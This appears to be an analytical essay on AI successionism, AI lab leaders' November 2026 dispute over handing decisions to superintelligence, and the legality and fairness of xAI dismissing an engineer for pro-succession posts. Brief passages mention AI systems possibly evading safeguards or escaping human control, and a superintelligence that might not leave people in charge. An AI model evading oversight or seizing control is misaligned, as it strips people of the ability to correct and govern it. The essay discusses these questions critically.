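The people taking the risk also don't know how big it is. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published estimates from about 50 researchers of the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. One of the researchers was the mathematician Olle Häggström, who has also written about successionism. Häggström (2026), in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*, reports that the answers varied widely. The three highest, including his own, came from mathematicians at Chalmers, a Swedish university.

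One respondent put the risk at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AIs can deliberately get around safeguards or act beyond human control. Häggström thought such evidence already existed, and added that a lack of clear proof would not make the probability zero. Because the question combines extinction with loss of control, none of the answers can be used as p, the chance of extinction in Druggan's gamble.

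Better forecasts would narrow the range, and polls could show how many people would accept the bet, but neither could show that a majority has the right to accept it on behalf of those who refuse.

### Inevitability

Some people who dread succession agree with Sutton that it is coming. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option. He ​most feared that everyone might die. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had already found this way of thinking common there.

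A verified halt by the leading developers would refute the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence. Failure to agree on a halt would support the claim less strongly, because people who think a halt is impossible don't try very hard to arrange one. Kulveit adds that claims to know where history is heading deserve suspicion because every genocidal ideology has made them, but many harmless movements have made them too.

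Even if superintelligence arrives, humans might not have to lose control to it. Chess is a more encouraging example than Alexander's argument about mergers suggests. Programs have played far better than any human for years, yet people still run the chess federations and write the rules. But chess programs have no goals beyond the game, and a superintelligence that did might not leave people in charge.

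### Building later or never

In a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander described two futures. In one, scientists get the time and resources to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before anyone builds superintelligence. In the other, a ban on smarter-than-human AI lasts forever. Alexander thinks a permanent ban would mean a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

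A ban could also last only until developers met certain conditions. Kulveit wants humans to become wiser first, individually and collectively, and then decide whether to hand anything over.

Some people want to build superintelligence quickly because they fear that humanity will not survive on its own. One online commenter saw a very high risk that without superintelligence, humanity would die out within a thousand years or end up in a dictatorship. If the chance of extinction without superintelligence were 0.1 percent a year, a made-up figure, it would add up to about 63 percent over a thousand years but only about 2 percent over 20 years. A 20-year delay would therefore still improve humanity's odds of survival if it cut the chance of superintelligence killing everyone from 10 percent to 7.

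A permanent ban would leave humanity facing the full 63 percent. On these numbers, the commenter's fear is a good reason not to ban superintelligence forever but a weak reason to build it now. The comparison depends on how much a delay would improve safety, which nobody has measured. Researchers could learn something about this by tracking whether methods of controlling AI improve faster than AI itself.

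### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Everyone could survive such a handoff, so the argument was not about extinction.

The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give AI systems decision-making power. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

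Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car.

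Amodei also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

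Amodei's denial is weak evidence of what his employees think, since their views may differ from his. Teslo's conversation suggests that at least one person at a big lab expects AI to rule, but Teslo does not name the lab, and the man was resigned to the idea rather than in favor of it.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear when the task is driving a car, but less clear for larger tasks. An AI that set interest rates, allocated hospital beds and drafted laws would be completing tasks, but it would also in effect be governing. Amodei's appeal to democracy suggests a better test, which is whether voters could take back control of those decisions. A permanent handoff that voters freely chose would still be a hard case, because their grandchildren, though alive and perhaps well looked after, could not reverse a choice they had no part in.

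## Whether the dismissal was a free-speech matter

Someone can reject everything Druggan wrote about succession and still object to xAI dismissing him for writing it. Whether xAI could legally dismiss him is a separate question from whether it should have. The law mostly favors the company, though California's statutes give Druggan more grounds for a challenge than people might expect.

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for their opinions. It would apply to a public university that fired a professor over the same posts, but not to xAI, which is a private company. Employment in the US is at will by default, so xAI could dismiss Druggan for any reason the law does not forbid, unless his contract gave him more protection. The terms of his contract are unknown.

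To win a case, then, Druggan would probably need a statute that forbids whatever reason xAI had. That reason is also unknown. If it was his posts, California's law matters most because xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, though Druggan's work location doesn't appear in any of the accounts of the episode.

### Political activity and conduct off duty

Section 1101 of California's Labor Code bars employers from having any rule or policy that keeps employees out of politics or tends to control their political activities (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1101*). Section 1102 bars them from threatening dismissal to push employees toward or away from a political course of action (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*).

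An opinion about humanity's future might count as political. *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*, a guide from the nonprofit Legal Aid at Work, notes that "political" has a broad definition. In a 1979 case about discrimination against gay workers, the California Supreme Court interpreted the term to include promoting a cause as well as a candidate. Druggan's February 2025 post calling for a worthy successor looks something like promoting a cause, but "Selfish tbh" does not, and he doesn't ask for a law or a vote in any of the posts his critics quote.

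Druggan would also have to show that xAI had a policy against such posts or had tried to coerce him. A manager's dislike of one post would not be enough. To explain the firing, an anonymous forum poster guessed that Druggan's contract had a clause about harmful public statements, but such a clause could help Druggan in court. xAI could answer that the posts hurt its business. Legal Aid at Work warns that employers may fire people whose political activity significantly disrupts the business. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, calls California's rules on political speech vague, so it is hard to say who would win.

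The rules on off-duty conduct look more promising for Druggan at first. Section 96(k), quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), lets the state's Labor Commissioner pursue wages lost by workers who were dismissed for lawful conduct in their own time and away from the workplace. Section 98.6, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), forbids employers to fire people for such conduct and entitles workers fired for it to reinstatement and lost wages. If the employer acts within 90 days of the protected conduct, the law presumes the worker's claim is valid unless the employer rebuts it. CalChamber's *Lawful Conduct Outside of Work and Discrimination Protection*, a guide for employers, lists exercising free speech rights as an example of lawful off-duty conduct. On a plain reading, the law would protect something Druggan posted from home in the evening.

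California's appeals courts have read section 96(k) more narrowly. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003) and *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice* (2004), they held that it creates no new rights and only helps workers recover wages when another law already protects what they did. The worker in *Grinzi* relied on the First Amendment and lost because her employer was private. On that reading, Druggan would still have to argue that his posts were political.

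### Collective action and whistleblowing

Federal labor law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. Druggan posted alone, and in his posts about human extinction he was not asking xAI to protect his coworkers from it.

Whistleblower law does not fit his case any better. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. They can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them or to a coworker with the power to investigate. Druggan reported no violation, and he was addressing the public.

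SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI systems, goes further by protecting some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists xAI and OpenAI as the only companies publicly known to be covered in January 2026. This extra protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, they must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

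Human extinction easily passes that threshold. But Druggan's posts discussed whether the risk was acceptable and gave no information about a particular danger at xAI. An engineer who told California's attorney general that Grok was about to help someone build a biological weapon would give officials information they could act on. In any case, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, apparently after Druggan had lost his job.

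No record of a legal claim by Druggan has turned up, though he could have complained privately to the Labor Commissioner. Such complaints generally must be filed within a year of the dismissal. If the anonymous thread that was in a search index on 7 December 2025 is about him, that deadline is 7 December 2026 at the latest. A lawsuit may have a longer deadline.

### Three other disputes at Musk's companies

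Benjamin De Kraker's dispute with xAI was about confidentiality. His ranking of AI systems for coding had put Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked it as still to be determined. By his account in Windows Central, xAI said he had revealed confidential information by acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. He pointed out that the company and Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public.

Companies have an ordinary interest in keeping unreleased products secret, and they can enforce that secrecy whatever an employee thinks of the product. That interest was weak in De Kraker's case if he is right that the information was already public. It does not apply to Druggan, whose known posts revealed nothing about xAI's products. xAI also gave De Kraker the chance to delete his post and keep his job. Nobody has reported that it offered Druggan the same choice.

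Devin Kim's case is about safety reporting and fits whistleblower law much more easily. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June. In it, Kim says he complained repeatedly from December 2024 onward that Grok lacked safeguards, warning that it might help people make bombs or biological weapons and later that it treated racial groups differently. He says he sent a written report on discrimination to xAI's legal department around August 2025 and briefed Musk on 12 September, and that Jimmy Ba, the xAI cofounder who supervised him, fired him three days later.

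In his complaint, Kim connects these warnings to particular laws, including a federal statute on distributing information about weapons and California's consumer protection law. Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations, so a general worry about AI would not be enough. If a court accepts that the section covers his reports, the 90-day presumption in section 98.6 should help him.

These are allegations, and xAI may dispute them. Neither xAI nor its current owner, SpaceX, immediately responded to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

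The SpaceX dispute began in June 2022, when employees circulated an internal letter calling Musk's behavior on Twitter an embarrassment and asking the company to separate itself from his personal brand. Hetzner (2022) reports in *SpaceX has reportedly fired the employees behind the letter* that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff the company had dismissed a number of those involved. She wrote that colleagues had felt bullied into supporting the letter, which she called "overreaching activism".

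The SpaceX employees who wrote the letter acted together, and their complaint that managers treated employees as "consumable resources" was about working conditions. Federal protection for collective action therefore fits their case far better than Druggan's, though SpaceX could argue that much of the letter was about Musk's public image. Hetzner wrote the article as news of the firings broke, so it does not report how the dispute ended or whether the firings were lawful.

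### Whether xAI should have dismissed him

Even if xAI could lawfully fire Druggan for his posts, doing so may have been wrong. The case for firing him is that people who build powerful AI often have to judge how much a warning sign matters, for example when deciding whether to delay a release for another test or mention an odd result. Druggan considers superintelligence valuable enough to risk human extinction, so he might go ahead where a colleague would stop. xAI could reasonably worry about that without suspecting him of sabotage.

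Kim alleges in his lawsuit that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to create superintelligence as fast as possible. He also alleges that Ba resisted safeguards for Grok 4 and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. If this is true, indifference to human survival can affect a company's decisions when the person who feels it has authority. But Ba's alleged remark was fatalistic, whereas Druggan hoped that humans would survive, and there is no public record of Druggan neglecting safety or having any authority over releases.

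The first argument against firing him is that he was stating a philosophical view. Richard Sutton has defended a similar one in lectures and interviews. Employees can think a rule is too cautious and still follow it, and an employer can usually judge them by whether they do.

One of the anonymous forum posters argued that punishing candor teaches others to hide what they think. Kim's allegations give this some support. By Kim's account, Ba made his remark privately, to a subordinate, and still had the power to fire him about a year later. A company that acts only on public posts would miss someone who made such a remark in private. It would also be less likely to hear such remarks in future, because employees would have learned to be careful.

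xAI could have responded to the worry about his judgment without dismissing him. When a judge learns that a potential juror cannot be impartial, the judge excuses that person from the case and does not punish the opinion. xAI could similarly have moved Druggan away from decisions about safety and releases. This would still discourage candor, but less than firing him would. It might also have been difficult at a company where so much of the engineering goes into one AI system, and whether xAI considered it is unknown.

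On the available evidence, the case for dismissing Druggan is weaker than the case against it. It would be much stronger if he had been responsible for safety or had said he would ignore the company's rules.

### Whether Musk was inconsistent

Hetzner reported that after the SpaceX firings, critics on social media called Musk a hypocrite for describing himself as a "free-speech absolutist". Whether the same charge applies to Druggan's dismissal depends on what Musk meant by the phrase. If he meant only that people should be able to post lawful opinions on his social network, he has kept to that with Druggan, who was still posting there in March 2026.

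Musk went further in August 2023, when he promised on X to pay the legal bills of people whose employers had treated them unfairly for something they posted or liked there. Firing an engineer for a post on X is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the firing was fair.

Musk's July 2025 remarks about AI are harder to compare with Druggan's. He said he expected a good outcome but had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad one. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) also quotes him as calling the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying". He was building the technology anyway, so like Druggan, he was prepared to go ahead without being sure it would turn out well.

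But Musk did not say that the machines' worth would make a bad outcome acceptable, and he did not call a parent selfish for wanting a child to live. xAI was inconsistent if it fired Druggan for being willing to take the risk, since its founder was taking it too, but not if it fired him for seeming not to care who died.

Either way, the charge of hypocrisy applies to Musk personally only if he took part in the decision. Torres says he did but gives no source. When De Kraker announced that he had resigned, Musk replied, "That's weird", which suggests that xAI's managers sometimes threatened employees over their posts without asking him.
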